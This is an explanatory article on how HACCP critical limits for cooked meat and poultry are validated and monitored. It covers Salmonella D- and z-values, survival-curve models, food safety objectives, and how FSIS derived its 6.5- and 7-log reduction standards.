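# How HACCP Critical Limits Are Validated and Monitored, and What AI Safeguards Would Need to Match Them

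## What is a critical limit, and what evidence stands behind it?

Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP, pronounced "hassip") is a system that food businesses use to keep food from making people ill. A business works out what could go wrong at each step of production, picks the steps where control is essential, and sets a measurable condition, called a critical limit, for each of those steps, such as a temperature or an acidity. Staff check that the limits are met while they make the food, so that safety doesn't rest mainly on tests of the finished product.

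Raw beef can carry *Salmonella*, a bacterium that causes diarrhea and fever. To kill it, a plant that makes roast beef might heat each roast until every part reaches at least 145°F (62.8°C), then keep it at that temperature or above for at least four minutes. This combination comes from *Appendix A and Compliance Guidelines*, published in 1999 by the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture that oversees meat and poultry. Hotter meat needs less time. The current version of the guideline (FSIS, 2021) requires no holding time once the inside of the meat reaches 158°F (70°C), because the bacteria die almost instantly at that temperature.

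The terms for this cooking step come from the international reference text, Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022), which the UN's food and health agencies publish. *Salmonella* is the hazard, meaning a biological, chemical or physical agent in food that could harm health. Cooking is the critical control point (CCP), a step at which the plant applies a control that is essential for a significant hazard. The 145°F and the four minutes are critical limits, which separate acceptable food from unacceptable food. A roast that stays at 145°F for only two minutes has missed the time limit. This is called a deviation, and Codex advises businesses to treat it as a sign that they have probably produced unsafe food.

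The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996) defines a critical limit differently, as the maximum or minimum value to which a plant must control the hazard itself. Read literally, the limit for a roast would be a count of *Salmonella*, but plants measure temperature while the meat cooks. Codex Alimentarius recommends physical and chemical measurements over microbiological tests for monitoring because they are quick. The temperature is a proxy, so someone has to supply evidence connecting it to the bacteria.

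FSIS has found plants that mistakenly set their ovens to the temperatures in its tables, which are for the inside of the meat. Setting an oven to 145°F does not guarantee that the inside of a roast reaches 145°F.

### Where HACCP came from

HACCP grew out of the American space program. In the early 1960s the food company Pillsbury worked with NASA and the US Army's Natick laboratories on food for astronauts. According to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, the team at first tested finished food thoroughly and destroyed one batch after another when it found irregularities. Testing uses up the food, and a small sample can easily miss rare contamination. From 1963 the Apollo program required its contractors to look for potential points of failure in advance, using an approach based partly on a military method called Failure Mode and Effects Analysis. The program office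 intended this for spacecraft hardware, but food also counted as mission-critical. Howard Bauman, Pillsbury's microbiologist, and Paul Lachance of NASA reduced the approach to three principles: find the hazards, identify the points at which to control them, and monitor those points with frequent measurements. Others later added four more principles, including critical limits.

Pillsbury presented the system at the National Conference on Food Protection in 1971, with little immediate effect. That summer two people died of botulism from canned soup, and the canners' trade association petitioned the Food and Drug Administration for regulations. In 1973 makers of low-acid canned food became the first companies subject to HACCP rules, and they remained the only ones for about two decades. In 1992 a federal advisory committee on microbiological criteria for food recommended the seven principles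 that underlie the later US meat rules (FSIS, 2015). An *E. coli* outbreak in 1993 then led the meat and poultry industries themselves to lobby for regulation, and FSIS published its HACCP rule for meat and poultry in July 1996. Codex issued international HACCP guidelines in 1993, if the date in *Historical View* (2006), a timeline on a consultants' blog, is right. Codex has revised them several times since, most recently in 2022.

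### The seven principles

In the current Codex edition, slightly paraphrased, a business must:

1. Analyze the hazards and identify measures that control them.
2. Determine the critical control points.
3. Set validated critical limits.
4. Monitor each critical control point.
5. Decide in advance what to do after a deviation.
6. Validate the plan as a whole, then verify that the system works as intended.
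7. Document the procedures and keep records.

According to Food Safety Magazine, the 2020 revision added the word "validated" to the third principle when it renamed the principles to build validation into them.

The later HACCP principles depend on how well the business did the first, hazard analysis. Critical control points exist only for significant hazards, those reasonably likely to occur at an unacceptable level without control. Ordinary hygiene, such as cleaning and staff handwashing, has to deal with the rest. If a business finds a significant hazard that it can't control at any step, under Codex it should change the product or the process.

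Roast beef has a second critical control point, cooling, which limits the growth of bacteria that cooking doesn't kill. Some bacteria form spores that survive cooking, and these bacteria grow well in warm meat once their competitors are dead, so the plant has to cool the beef quickly. When FSIS drew up its cooling standard, it proposed letting *Clostridium perfringens*, a spore-former that causes food poisoning, multiply no more than tenfold.

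### Counting in logs

At a constant temperature, heat kills roughly the same proportion of a bacterial population in each equal stretch of time. The D-value is the time needed to kill 90% of a given microbe at that temperature. Food microbiologists therefore measure the reduction in tenfold steps, or logs. Each extra log leaves a tenth as many bacteria alive.

| Log reduction | Share killed | Survivors from 10 million cells |
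|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 99% | 100,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 100 |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 10 |
| 7 | 99.99999% | 1 |

In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Requirements for the production of cooked beef, roast beef* (2021) sets a performance standard for roast beef, which specifies the result but lets the plant choose the method. The plant must achieve a 6.5-log reduction of *Salmonella*, or an alternative that gives an equivalent probability that no living *Salmonella* remain. On the scale above, a 6.5-log reduction would leave about three cells out of 10 million.

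The survivor counts in the table are averages. FSIS's *Performance Standards for the Production of Certain Meat and Poultry Products* (1999) defines an x-log reduction as a treatment after which any given bacterium has a 1 in 10ˣ probability of being alive. If there are N bacteria at the start, the expected number of survivors is N/10ˣ. When that number is well below one, it is roughly the probability that at least one bacterium survives. For example, if a roast contains 1,000 *Salmonella* cells, a 6.5-log reduction leaves an expected 0.0003 survivors, so roughly one such roast in 3,000 would still hold a living cell. If the roast starts with 10 million cells, the same treatment leaves about three on average, and nearly every roast holds at least one. The number of survivors therefore depends on how contaminated the raw meat was as well as on the log reduction.

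FSIS also treats *Salmonella* as an indicator for other pathogens, reasoning that heat sufficient to destroy it in cooked meat would destroy most of them too.

### Validation, monitoring and verification

Three activities supply evidence about a critical limit, and people who are new to HACCP often run them together.

Codex Alimentarius defines validation as obtaining evidence that a control measure, "if properly implemented", is capable of controlling the hazard to a specified outcome. For the roast beef, that means evidence that 145°F for four minutes achieves a 6.5-log reduction. The plant needn't run the experiment itself, because Codex accepts published studies, mathematical models and guidance from authorities, provided that the limits fit the plant's own product and operation.

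The US Code of Federal Regulations also requires a plant with a new HACCP plan to test repeatedly, during an initial period, whether its control points, limits, monitoring and corrective actions are adequate. FSIS accordingly splits validation into design, which is the scientific support, and execution, which is data showing that the plant can do what the science calls for. (Codex also calls for evidence from production when the system starts up.) In 2015, more than 15 years after the rules took effect, FSIS reported that most plants had assembled their scientific support but many had never gathered the in-plant data. The in-plant data doesn't have to be microbiological. FSIS encourages plants to collect microbiological data but doesn't require it if the scientific support is adequate and the plant can show that it follows the parameters in that support, so a cooking step can be fully validated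 without anyone ever having counted bacteria at that plant.

Monitoring is planned measurement during production, in which a person or a recording instrument takes the temperature of the beef and times the hold. Codex prefers continuous monitoring where possible, because a deviation can go unnoticed between readings. US plants must record the actual values as they take them, rather than just tick a box.

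Verification covers the other checks on whether the control is working, or has worked, as intended. These include calibrating the thermometer, watching the worker who takes the readings, reviewing the records, and having a laboratory test product samples. Under Codex guidelines, someone other than the person who does the monitoring should carry out these checks. US plants must also review the records for each product before shipping it, and must reassess the whole plan at least once a year and whenever a relevant change occurs, for example in raw materials, recipe, equipment or production volume.

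In the United States, "verification" can mean three things, according to FSIS training slides (2020): the whole HACCP principle, which includes initial validation and reassessment; the narrower ongoing checks; and the procedures FSIS staff use to see whether a plant meets the regulations. The Codex definitions are clearer because they separate validation from verification. A plant with calibrated thermometers and complete records will pass its verification checks even if its time and temperature limits were wrong from the start.

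### The five links

The evidence behind the four minutes at 145°F forms a chain, and other critical limits rest on much the same one:

1. A tolerable risk. Someone decides how much of the hazard is acceptable in the food as people will eat it. FSIS's aim for ready-to-eat cooked meat was a product with no living pathogens of concern.
2. A required log reduction, or a limit on growth. For roast beef this is 6.5 logs of *Salmonella* in the oven.
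3. Process conditions that achieve the reduction. These are the 145°F and the four minutes, together with conditions that are easy to overlook. FSIS also wants moist heat, because bacteria on a dry surface tolerate heat better, and it recommends that the meat spend no more than six hours warming from 50°F to 130°F.
4. Proof that the plant can meet those conditions, with its own ovens and its own roasts.
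5. Routine readings, which show that it met them today.

Different people supply each of these, from regulators and microbiologists to the worker with the probe, and disputes can start with the first item. Dean Cliver, a food-safety professor at the University of California, Davis, argued in IFT's *HACCP Is Dead* that the space program had no tolerable level. A critical control point had to prevent or eliminate the hazard, and NASA excluded foods that lacked an adequate one. Once regulators imposed HACCP on ordinary food, he wrote, a control point sometimes came to mean a step that merely reduced the hazard to an "acceptable level", which he thought made the term meaningless. For raw ground beef and poultry, he favored irradiation. But FSIS's arithmetic implies a small chance that a pathogen survives even a very thorough cook, so some tolerance is hard to avoid, even if nobody states it.

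A break further down the chain can be harder to spot, because the readings may look perfect. The tables for cooked beef also offer combinations of lower temperature and longer time. RiverStone Health's *Time and Temperature Table for Cooked Beef or Pork (not Poultry)*, a health department's copy of the federal figures, gives 112 minutes at 130°F (54.4°C) for a 6.5-log reduction. A note above the figures says the guidelines are a validated process "if followed precisely". For the 2025 study *Validation of D- and z-values for Salmonella, Listeria monocytogenes*, McMinn, Houser and colleagues mixed about 100 million *Salmonella* cells per gram into beef and cooked it in pilot-plant equipment. At 145°F with a five-minute hold, the process killed more than 7 logs. This supports the familiar limit, though the test ran a minute longer than the minimum and the total includes bacteria that died while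 the meat was warming up. At 130°F, the process had killed fewer than 4 logs after two hours, short of the table's 6.5.

A plant that ran this second cook would have held the meat eight minutes longer than the table requires, yet left over 300 times as many surviving *Salmonella* as a 6.5-log process would. In follow-up trials at 130°F, the meat needed at least four hours to reach even a 5-log reduction. The researchers thought the slow warm-up was the likely cause, because *Salmonella* heated gradually took more than twice as long to die at 130°F as *Salmonella* put straight into the heat. They endorsed the federal guidelines only for cooks that finish at 145°F or above.

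## How do laboratories measure how fast heat kills a pathogen?

In a thermal death experiment, researchers heat many small, identical samples of contaminated food at one fixed temperature, remove some at intervals, and count the surviving bacteria. Repeating this at several temperatures gives them a D-value and a z-value, which they can use to calculate holding times for temperatures they didn't test. The times in FSIS's cooking table for meat, including the 112 minutes at 130°F that fell so far short in the pilot plant, go back to an experiment of this kind published in 1978.

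### The experiment, step by step

McMinn, King and colleagues had already measured D-values in the laboratory before they ran those pilot-plant trials. In *Processed Meat Thermal Processing Food Safety* (2018), they began with five strains of *Salmonella*: two from patients and one each from a chicken ovary, a cheesecake and a jar of peanut butter. They grew each strain separately and mixed them in equal numbers. Using a mixture keeps the result from depending on one unusually heat-sensitive strain, because the last survivors will mostly belong to the most heat-resistant strain.

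Next they ground beef with the salt, sugar and phosphate used in deli roast beef, and mixed in bacteria until each gram held about 100 million cells, or 8 logs. They put one-gram portions into plastic pouches, flattened them to a millimeter thick so that the whole sample would heat almost at once, and sealed them under vacuum. The samples reached the target temperature in 4 to 12 seconds. In a thick piece of meat, the center would heat much more slowly than the surface, making it impossible to tell which temperature had killed the cells.

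The researchers then put the pouches in a water bath at 130, 140, 150 or 160°F (54.4, 60.0, 65.6 or 71.1°C). At each sampling time they moved three pouches to ice water to stop the killing. They sampled about every 15 minutes at 130°F and every 90 seconds at 140°F.

To count survivors, the researchers mixed each sample with a buffer solution, diluted it in tenfold steps and spread the dilutions on plates of nutrient gel. After a day in an incubator, each living cell or clump of cells grows into a visible colony, so microbiologists report the count in colony-forming units (CFU). The method couldn't count below 100 CFU per gram, or 2 logs. Because the samples started at 8 logs, the experiment could measure a reduction of 6 logs at most.

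The number of surviving bacteria a laboratory counts depends partly on the gel used to grow them. Laboratories often use a selective gel, which suppresses other species, but heat-damaged *Salmonella* may fail to grow on it even if they could recover in food. McMinn and colleagues added a thin layer of ordinary gel on top to give injured cells a better chance of growing.

Finally they plotted the logarithm of the count against time and fitted a line to at least four points on the straight part of the curve, leaving out the flattened end. The D-value is the number of minutes the line takes to fall by one log, and they averaged it over two trials.

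### The two formulas

The straight line follows from one assumption: at a fixed temperature, every cell has the same chance of dying in the next minute, however long it has already been hot. If N₀ cells are alive at the start and N after t minutes, then

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

and, taking logarithms,

log₁₀(N₀/N) = t/D

The left-hand side is the log reduction, n, so the time needed is t = n × D. In the 2018 experiment, *Salmonella* in the roast beef mixture had a D-value of 0.70 minutes at 140°F, so a 6.5-log reduction would take about 4.6 minutes.

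D-values shrink quickly as the temperature rises. When researchers plot the logarithm of D against temperature they usually get another roughly straight line, and the z-value is the number of degrees over which D falls tenfold. From D-values D₁ and D₂ at temperatures T₁ and T₂,

z = (T₂ − T₁) / log₁₀(D₁/D₂)

So if D is known at a reference temperature T₀, the time for an n-log reduction at any other temperature T is

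t = n × D(T₀) × 10^((T₀ − T)/z)

Food microbiologists call this the log-linear model. It contains two separate straight lines, one in time and one in temperature, and either can fail.

### Recovering D and z from the federal table

FSIS's meat table lists holding times rather than D-values, but it is easy to work backwards. For a 7-log reduction of *Salmonella* it asks for 121 minutes at 130°F and 12 minutes at 140°F. Dividing each by 7 gives D-values of 17.3 and 1.71 minutes. (Sindelar and King, in *Food Safety* (2013), do the same division for 140°F.) The ratio of the two is almost exactly ten, so

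z = 10 / log₁₀(17.3/1.71) ≈ 10°F, or about 5.5°C.

145°F is half a z-value above 140°F, so D should be smaller by a factor of 10^0.5, or 3.16. That makes D 0.54 minutes, and a 7-log reduction should take 3.8 minutes.

| Internal temperature | Formula, 7 logs | FSIS table, 7 logs |
|---|---|---|
| 130°F (54.4°C) | 121 min (used to fit) | 121 min |
| 140°F (60.0°C) | 12 min (used to fit) | 12 min |
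| 145°F (62.8°C) | 3.8 min | 5 min |
| 158°F (70.0°C) | 11 seconds | 0 |

The FSIS table lists 5 minutes at 145°F, as quoted in a 2025 paper by McMinn and colleagues. That is a little over a minute longer than the formula gives, though some of the gap may be rounding, since the table uses whole minutes and the times are short. At 158°F the formula gives the longer time, 11 seconds, because it never reaches zero, while FSIS treats the kill as instant. Those 11 seconds hardly matter in a real roast, because the center stays hot for longer than that after the meat leaves the oven.

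The z-value also determines how much a temperature error reduces the kill. If z is 10°F and the thermometer reads 2°F too high, the meat is 2°F cooler than intended, and D is 1.6 times as long. A cooking step meant to achieve a 6.5-log reduction would then achieve about 4.1 logs.

### The beef study behind the table

In the 1970s, outbreaks of *Salmonella* poisoning from rare roast beef led the Department of Agriculture to require that all cooked beef reach 145°F inside, which is too hot for rare meat. Meat packers asked for alternatives, and the department said it would consider them if the industry supplied D-values for *Salmonella* in meat, since the existing values had been measured in broth. Several trade associations paid for the work, and the department approved the protocol.

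In a 1978 study in the *Journal of Food Protection*, Goodfellow and Brown mixed six types of *Salmonella* into freshly ground, carefully trimmed beef and counted about 17 million cells per milliliter in the mixture. One type was a laboratory reference strain, one came from ground beef, and four came from outbreaks linked to meat. The D-values were 61 to 62 minutes at 125°F, 3.8 to 4.2 minutes at 135°F, and no more than 0.7 minutes at 145°F.

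The researchers used these measurements to draw up a processing table intended to eliminate 10 million *Salmonella* from the center of a roast while leaving the meat red. They then tested the table by cooking inoculated roasts under commercial conditions, and it worked for the center. Some *Salmonella* survived on the surface of dry-roasted beef, so they developed extra steps to kill them there. This is why FSIS is interested in humidity.

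The three D-values don't lie on a perfectly straight line. They give a z of about 8.4°F between 125 and 135°F and, using the upper figure of 0.7 minutes, about 13°F between 135 and 145°F. Across the whole range, z is about 10.3°F, close to the value calculated from the modern table. A single z averages out this change in slope, which causes little error between the tested temperatures. It is less reliable outside them, and the 158°F entry is 13°F above the highest temperature tested.

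Sindelar and King point out that processors have applied the table to ham, hot dogs, luncheon meat and jerky, although the original researchers developed and validated it only for *Salmonella* in roast beef.

### Poultry, fat and species

In 2005, FSIS published separate tables for chicken and turkey because *Salmonella* tolerated heat differently in the two meats. The tables drew on two 2001 studies by V. K. Juneja and colleagues. One modeled the bacteria's survival in poultry with different amounts of fat, and the other measured D- and z-values in chicken broth, beef, pork, turkey and chicken. A processor using a mixture of chicken and turkey follows the longer of the two times.

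Fat protects bacteria, probably by changing how much moisture the cells hold. *Thermal inactivation of Salmonella on chicken wings* cites Juneja's finding that raising the fat in ground chicken from 1 to 12% increased the D-values between 58 and 65°C and lengthened the lag before the bacteria began to die. In the poultry tables, the required hold at 160°F ranges from 13.7 to 26.9 seconds, depending on species and fat. At 145°F, turkey needs 10.6 minutes for a 7-log reduction, about twice as long as beef.

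Juneja's group found that fat has the same effect in beef. But FSIS lists fat as an additional critical parameter only for poultry, so its meat table gives the same time for lean and fatty beef.

### The 2018 check

The Wisconsin experiment let McMinn and colleagues compare the table with new measurements for three pathogens: *Salmonella*, *Listeria monocytogenes*, and the *E. coli* strains that produce Shiga toxin (STEC). These are some of the D-values, in minutes:

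| Pathogen and product | 130°F (54.4°C) | 140°F (60.0°C) | 150°F (65.6°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella*, roast beef | 9.34 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| *Salmonella*, turkey | 19.45 | 2.21 | 0.21 |
| *Salmonella*, ham | 16.40 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| STEC, roast beef | 34.11 | 1.26 | 0.17 |
| *Listeria*, roast beef | 48.14 | 7.25 | 1.71 |

At 140°F and above, the federal times appeared longer than necessary for *Salmonella* and STEC. By these figures, a seven-log reduction of *Salmonella* in roast beef at 140°F would take 4.9 minutes, and the federal table requires 12. At 130°F the table requires 121 minutes, but STEC in roast beef would need about 239.

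*Listeria* was harder to kill than *Salmonella* at every temperature. At 140°F in roast beef, a 7-log reduction would take about 51 minutes, more than four times the table's figure. This casts doubt on using *Salmonella* to stand in for other pathogens. The researchers add that raw meat rarely seems to carry enough *Listeria* to justify a 6.5-log target, but they judged the table's times too short even for a 5-log target.

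At 160°F, *Salmonella* and STEC were undetectable by the first sample, so the researchers had no curve to fit and could only estimate a D-value. At low temperatures, results could vary widely between trials. The D-value of 9.34 minutes for *Salmonella* in roast beef at 130°F comes from two trials and has a standard deviation of 4.71 minutes. It implies that a 6.5-log reduction takes 61 minutes, which later pilot-plant trials contradicted.

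### Why D-values for one pathogen disagree

Published D-values for *Salmonella* at 140°F vary a good deal even in similar meat. McMinn and colleagues found 2.21 minutes in turkey. An earlier study of lean chicken patties reported 8.09 minutes, and two studies by Juneja's group found 4.82 to 5.43 minutes.

Strain is one reason the results differ. The chicken-patty study included *Salmonella* Senftenberg, which is exceptionally heat-resistant, and the Wisconsin mixture did not. Less resistant types also differ from one another. In *Synergistic Strategies of Heat and Peroxyacetic Acid Disinfection Treatments for Salmonella Control*, the most resistant type, *S.* Derby, had a lowest D-value of 4.65 minutes, compared with 2.4 minutes for *S.* Enteritidis.

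The laboratory method also affects the measured D-value. Juneja's group first irradiated the meat to remove other bacteria, then grew the surviving *Salmonella* on non-selective gel. Both steps probably let more damaged cells recover, which lengthens the D-value. It isn't obvious whether the longer or the shorter D-value is more accurate for a commercial roast. Commercial meat does carry other bacteria, but a damaged cell that recovers in food is a hazard even if it would not have grown on a selective plate.

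The temperature at which cells grow also affects their heat resistance. According to *Influence of growth temperature on thermal tolerance of leading foodborne pathogens*, *Salmonella* grown at 35°C had a D-value of 8.71 minutes when heated at 55°C, compared with 5.29 minutes for cells grown at 25°C. Cells grown at 45°C survived longest. When the cells were heated at 60°C, growth temperatures between 15 and 35°C made no significant difference.

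The food itself can make a larger difference than any of these. *Validation of a Simulated Commercial Frying Process to Control Salmonella in Donuts* gives a D-value of 8.6 minutes at 55°C in donut dough, and cites earlier work that found 28.6 minutes in hamburger bun dough and 62.2 minutes in muffin batter. The earlier work used a different Salmonella mixture that included Senftenberg, so strain explains some of the gap with the donuts, but not the difference between the bun dough and the muffin batter, which were tested with the same mixture.

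FoodNavigator's *Salmonella in ground beef less resistant to heat than whole cuts* (2009) describes a study in which *Salmonella* survived heat significantly better in whole beef than in ground beef, while how finely the beef was ground made no significant difference. Turkey breast shows the same pattern. One possible explanation is that bacteria shelter inside the muscle or attach to it. Yet both Goodfellow and Brown's D-values and the 2018 ones come from ground beef, because laboratories need thin, uniform samples. The 1978 table was at least supported by the test in whole roasts.

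### Where the straight line fails

Actual survival curves often have a shoulder, a tail, or both. A shoulder is a delay at the start, when few cells die, and a tail is a flattening at the end, when the last survivors die more slowly than a straight line predicts. In *Validating Thermal Lethality to Salmonella enterica in Chicken Blood*, for example, the curves had straight stretches, with or without shoulders and tails, but were not linear overall.

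Both shapes break the assumption that every cell always has the same chance of dying. If cells can absorb some damage before it kills them, the curve starts with a shoulder. If some cells are tougher than others, the weak ones die first and the survivors are increasingly the tough ones, which gives a tail. A deliberate mixture of strains can produce a tail on its own. But some tails may be counting errors, because near the detection limit a plate may hold only a colony or two.

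The usual alternative is the Weibull model, which lets the curve bend:

log₁₀(N₀/N) = (t/δ)^p

Here δ (delta) is the time for the first log reduction and p describes the shape. When p equals 1 the curve is the familiar straight line and δ is the D-value. When p is above 1 the killing speeds up, as it does after a shoulder. When p is below 1 it slows down, as in a tail. The time for n logs becomes

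t = δ × n^(1/p)

so each further log takes a different amount of time.

Suppose a laboratory measures a 5-log reduction after 10 minutes and a plant needs 7 logs. Extending a straight line through that measurement gives 14 minutes. If the true curve has p = 0.7, 7 logs take 16.2 minutes, and a plant that stops at 14 gets only 6.3 logs, leaving nearly five times as many survivors as it planned for. If p = 1.5, 7 logs take only 12.5 minutes, so 14 would be more than enough. The 5-log measurement fits all three curves, so the laboratory needs measurements from earlier in the heating to tell them apart.

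In 2018, McMinn and colleagues saw tails in their survival curves after more than 5 logs of killing, as counts approached the detection limit. They tried Weibull and log-linear models with an added tail, but reported the straight-line D-values because they judged them suitably conservative. That is reasonable over the range where the line fits, but beyond it, a line fitted without the tail predicts fewer survivors than they counted. The experiment could measure at most 6 logs of killing, so their times for 6.5 and 7 logs are short extrapolations. Canners, who work to 12 logs against botulism, extrapolate much further.

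Extrapolation would not help if some cells could survive indefinitely at the chosen temperature. If one cell in a million could, the line would look straight for the first 5 logs of reduction, but no holding time would achieve 7.

### Extrapolating to other temperatures

Extrapolating D-values far beyond the measured temperatures is risky. The donut researchers measured D-values between 55 and 61°C, because at higher temperatures too many cells died during warm-up to leave a usable curve. The inside of a frying donut reached about 119°C. With their z-value of 10°C, the formula gives a D-value at that temperature of roughly two ten-thousandths of a second, which is too short to verify by experiment. The researchers warned that extrapolating so far could cause problems with linearity, and used the D-values only to describe heat resistance at the start of frying.

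D-values failed more visibly in fast ovens. In *Thermal Inactivation of Salmonella and Listeria Monocytogenes in Beef Patties, Chicken Patties*, Mcminn, Sindelar and colleagues cooked products in impingement ovens, which blow jets of hot air at the food. Based on the D-values, at least 5 logs of *Salmonella* should have died instantly at 160°F (71.1°C), but this did not happen in cooks of four minutes or less. *Salmonella* also outlasted *Listeria* in these ovens, the reverse of the water bath result. The researchers thought more humid air might be necessary.

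The slow cook at 130°F fell short of its predicted kill by far more. An industry spreadsheet using the 2018 values predicted a reduction of 15 to 39 logs after two hours at that temperature, depending on which D-value the calculation started from, but the pilot plant achieved only 3.21 logs.

Part of that implausible range seems to come from an error in the published z-values. The 2018 paper lists z in roast beef as 7.87°C for *Salmonella* and 6.14°C for *Listeria*, but recalculating from its own D-values swaps the two values. The 2025 predictions used 7.87°C for *Salmonella*. Combined with the D-value at 140°F, that gives 33 log reductions in two hours at 130°F, whereas 6.14°C gives 21. Correcting the z-value narrows the range, but the prediction is still many logs too high.

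The slow warm-up accounts for more of the failure. It gives bacteria time to adapt to heat by making protective proteins, and the thin pouches used in 2018 did not allow that time. So in 2025 the researchers repeated the pouch experiment at 130°F. The D-value was 10.3 minutes for *Salmonella* heated immediately, 14.4 minutes after three hours at 4°C, and 23.3 minutes after a gradual three-hour warm-up that copied the center of a cooking roast.

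At the last D-value, a 6.5-log reduction takes about two and a half hours, longer than the table's 112 minutes. But even at that D-value, two hours should give a reduction of about 5 logs, and the roasts showed only 3.21. The researchers concluded that heat adaptation could not fully explain the shortfall.

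## How large a reduction is required, and who decides?

A D-value converts a log reduction into minutes, but neither the D-value nor HACCP determines how many logs a food needs. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, said HACCP has an intrinsic weakness because it provides no information on what level of a hazard is acceptable. A regulator or an industry has to set that level.

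The usual calculation needs three inputs: how contaminated the worst plausible raw material is, how much of the food a person eats, and what chance of a surviving cell is tolerable. Suppose the worst raw meat carries 100 *Salmonella* per gram and a portion weighs 100 grams, so the portion starts with 10,000 cells, or 4 logs. If the regulator will accept a living cell in one such portion out of 1,000, the process has to bring the expected number of survivors down to 0.001. That is 3 logs below a single cell, so the total reduction required is 7 logs. If the regulator will accept only one portion in 100,000, the requirement rises to 9 logs. Contamination and portion size can be measured, but the regulator has to choose the tolerable chance of a survivor because it can't be determined by experiment.

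### The food safety objective

In 2002 the International Commission on Microbiological Specifications for Foods (ICMSF) introduced a more general version of this reasoning, and Codex followed in 2004, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Food Safety Objectives*. A food safety objective (FSO) is the highest level of a hazard that a food may contain when someone eats it. A process meets the objective if

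H₀ − ΣR + ΣI ≤ FSO

where H₀ is the level in the raw material, ΣR is the sum of all the reductions along the way, and ΣI is the sum of all the increases, whether from growth or from recontamination. Everything is in logs, so killing steps subtract and growth adds.

Gorris (2018) gives an example objective of no more than 3.5 logs of *Listeria monocytogenes*, or about 3,200 cells, per serving of a ready-to-eat food. If the ingredients bring in up to 5 logs per serving, and *Listeria*, which can grow in a refrigerator, increases by 1.5 logs before the food is eaten, then 5 − ΣR + 1.5 must be 3.5 or less, so the process must kill at least 3 logs. If a longer shelf life allows 2.5 logs of growth, the process must kill at least 4. For this reason, IFT's *Food Safety Objectives Aid in Risk Management* stresses controlling growth during storage, distribution and preparation, after the food leaves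 the manufacturer.

The tenfold limit on bacterial growth in the US cooling standard fits the same inequality. FSIS took about 10,000 *Clostridium perfringens* per gram as the worst plausible level in raw meat, because it had found 11,000 in one sample of ground chicken. It assumed that nearly all of them were spores that would survive cooking. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recommended a count of 100,000 per gram as one criterion for identifying a food as the cause of an outbreak. So 4 − 0 + ΣI ≤ 5, which leaves room for one log of growth. One commenter on the draft rule wanted to allow 3 logs of growth, assuming that only 10 spores per gram survived cooking and that 10,000 per gram was an acceptable final level. The commenter's sum, 1 − 0 + 3 = 4, is equally correct but uses different inputs.

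Gorris expects food safety managers to choose the reductions themselves when they design a food's production process. FSIS instead fixed the reduction in law. A commenter asked it to write only food safety objectives into the regulations, but FSIS refused because it wanted a measurable standard that its own staff could verify.

### Seven logs for poultry

FSIS's technical paper *Lethality and Stabilization Performance Standards for Certain Meat and Poultry Products* (1998) explains where the 7-log standard for cooked poultry comes from. In the mid-1990s the agency had surveyed raw meat and poultry nationwide. Among 581 samples of ground chicken and turkey, the highest *Salmonella* level was 2,300 per gram, found in one chicken sample. The highest level in turkey was 46 per gram. Most samples contained far less. In the chicken samples where technicians could count the bacteria, the typical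 level was 1.26 per gram.

The 2,300 was an estimate. Technicians put portions of a sample into nine tubes, three at each of three dilutions, noted which tubes grew *Salmonella*, and looked up the density that best fitted the pattern. This "most probable number" method is imprecise with only nine tubes. Assuming that the test would detect only 30% of the cells in a frozen sample, FSIS calculated that a true density of 37,500 per gram would still have given a result of 2,300 or less about 2.4% of the time. It adopted 37,500 as its worst case.

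Next it assumed that a person eats 100 grams of cooked poultry. Meat loses weight in cooking, so at a 70% yield that portion was 143 grams raw. Multiplying 143 by 37,500 gives about 5.4 million cells, or 6.7 logs. If each cell independently has the same chance of surviving, the number of survivors in that portion follows a binomial distribution:

| Survivors in a worst-case portion | After 6.5 logs | After 7 logs |
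|---|---|---|
| At least one | 79.5% | 39.4% |
| More than one | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| More than two | 21.3% | 1.4% |
| More than four | 2.3% | 0.017% |

FSIS based its choice on the bottom row. With a 7-log reduction, more than four *Salmonella* survive in about one worst-case portion in 5,750, and the agency judged that low enough. The technical paper gives no reason for setting the threshold at four rather than one or ten.

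In the top row, nearly four in ten worst-case portions would still hold at least one living cell, even though FSIS's stated aim was food without living pathogens. FSIS concluded that such food would pose effectively no health risk, but said it would treat any ready-to-eat product in which it found a living pathogen of concern as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell. In FSIS's defense, the worst case is extreme. A portion made from chicken at the typical countable level would start with about 180 cells, and a 7-log reduction would leave a survivor in roughly one such portion in 55,000.

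| Input to the poultry target | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reading | 2,300 per gram | Measured, in one sample |
| Share of cells the test detects | 30% | Assumed, from experience with deliberately contaminated samples |
| Confidence bound | 97.5% | Chosen, as a compromise between too strict and too lax |
| Portion and cooking yield | 100 grams, 70% | Assumed |
| Acceptable outcome | More than four survivors once in 5,750 worst-case portions | Chosen |

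Changing an assumption can shift the required reduction by a fraction of a log. If the test detected every cell, the upper bound would fall from 37,500 to 11,250 per gram, and a 6.5-log reduction would give poultry the same protection that a 7-log reduction gives it now. The choice of acceptable outcome matters more. If FSIS had wanted no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of any survivor in the worst-case portion, the same survey would have led to a 9.7-log reduction.

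The number 7 is also older than this calculation. FSIS had proposed it for both beef and poultry in May 1996, noting that its existing cooking rules already achieved it. Some of those rules were based on a 1978 roast beef table designed to achieve the same figure. The survey data gave the agency a reason to keep the number for poultry and to change it for beef.

### Half a log less for beef

FSIS could not determine a worst case from ground beef, because all nine tubes from the most contaminated sample grew *Salmonella*, which showed only that the level was above 110 per gram. It used a carcass survey instead. The highest reading there was 240 per square centimeter, from three pieces of meat mixed together. Since only 1 to 2% of carcasses tested positive, the agency thought it quite possible that all the bacteria had come from one piece, and tripled the figure to 720. Assuming a cut about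 0.8 centimeters thick with the bacteria mainly on its surface, 720 per square centimeter is about 720 per gram. That is half a log below the 2,300 in chicken, so FSIS also set the worst case for beef half a log lower, at 6.2 logs per portion. A 6.5-log reduction in beef then leaves the same distribution of survivors as a 7-log reduction in poultry. At 130°F, requiring 6.5 logs instead of 7 shortens the process by nine minutes.

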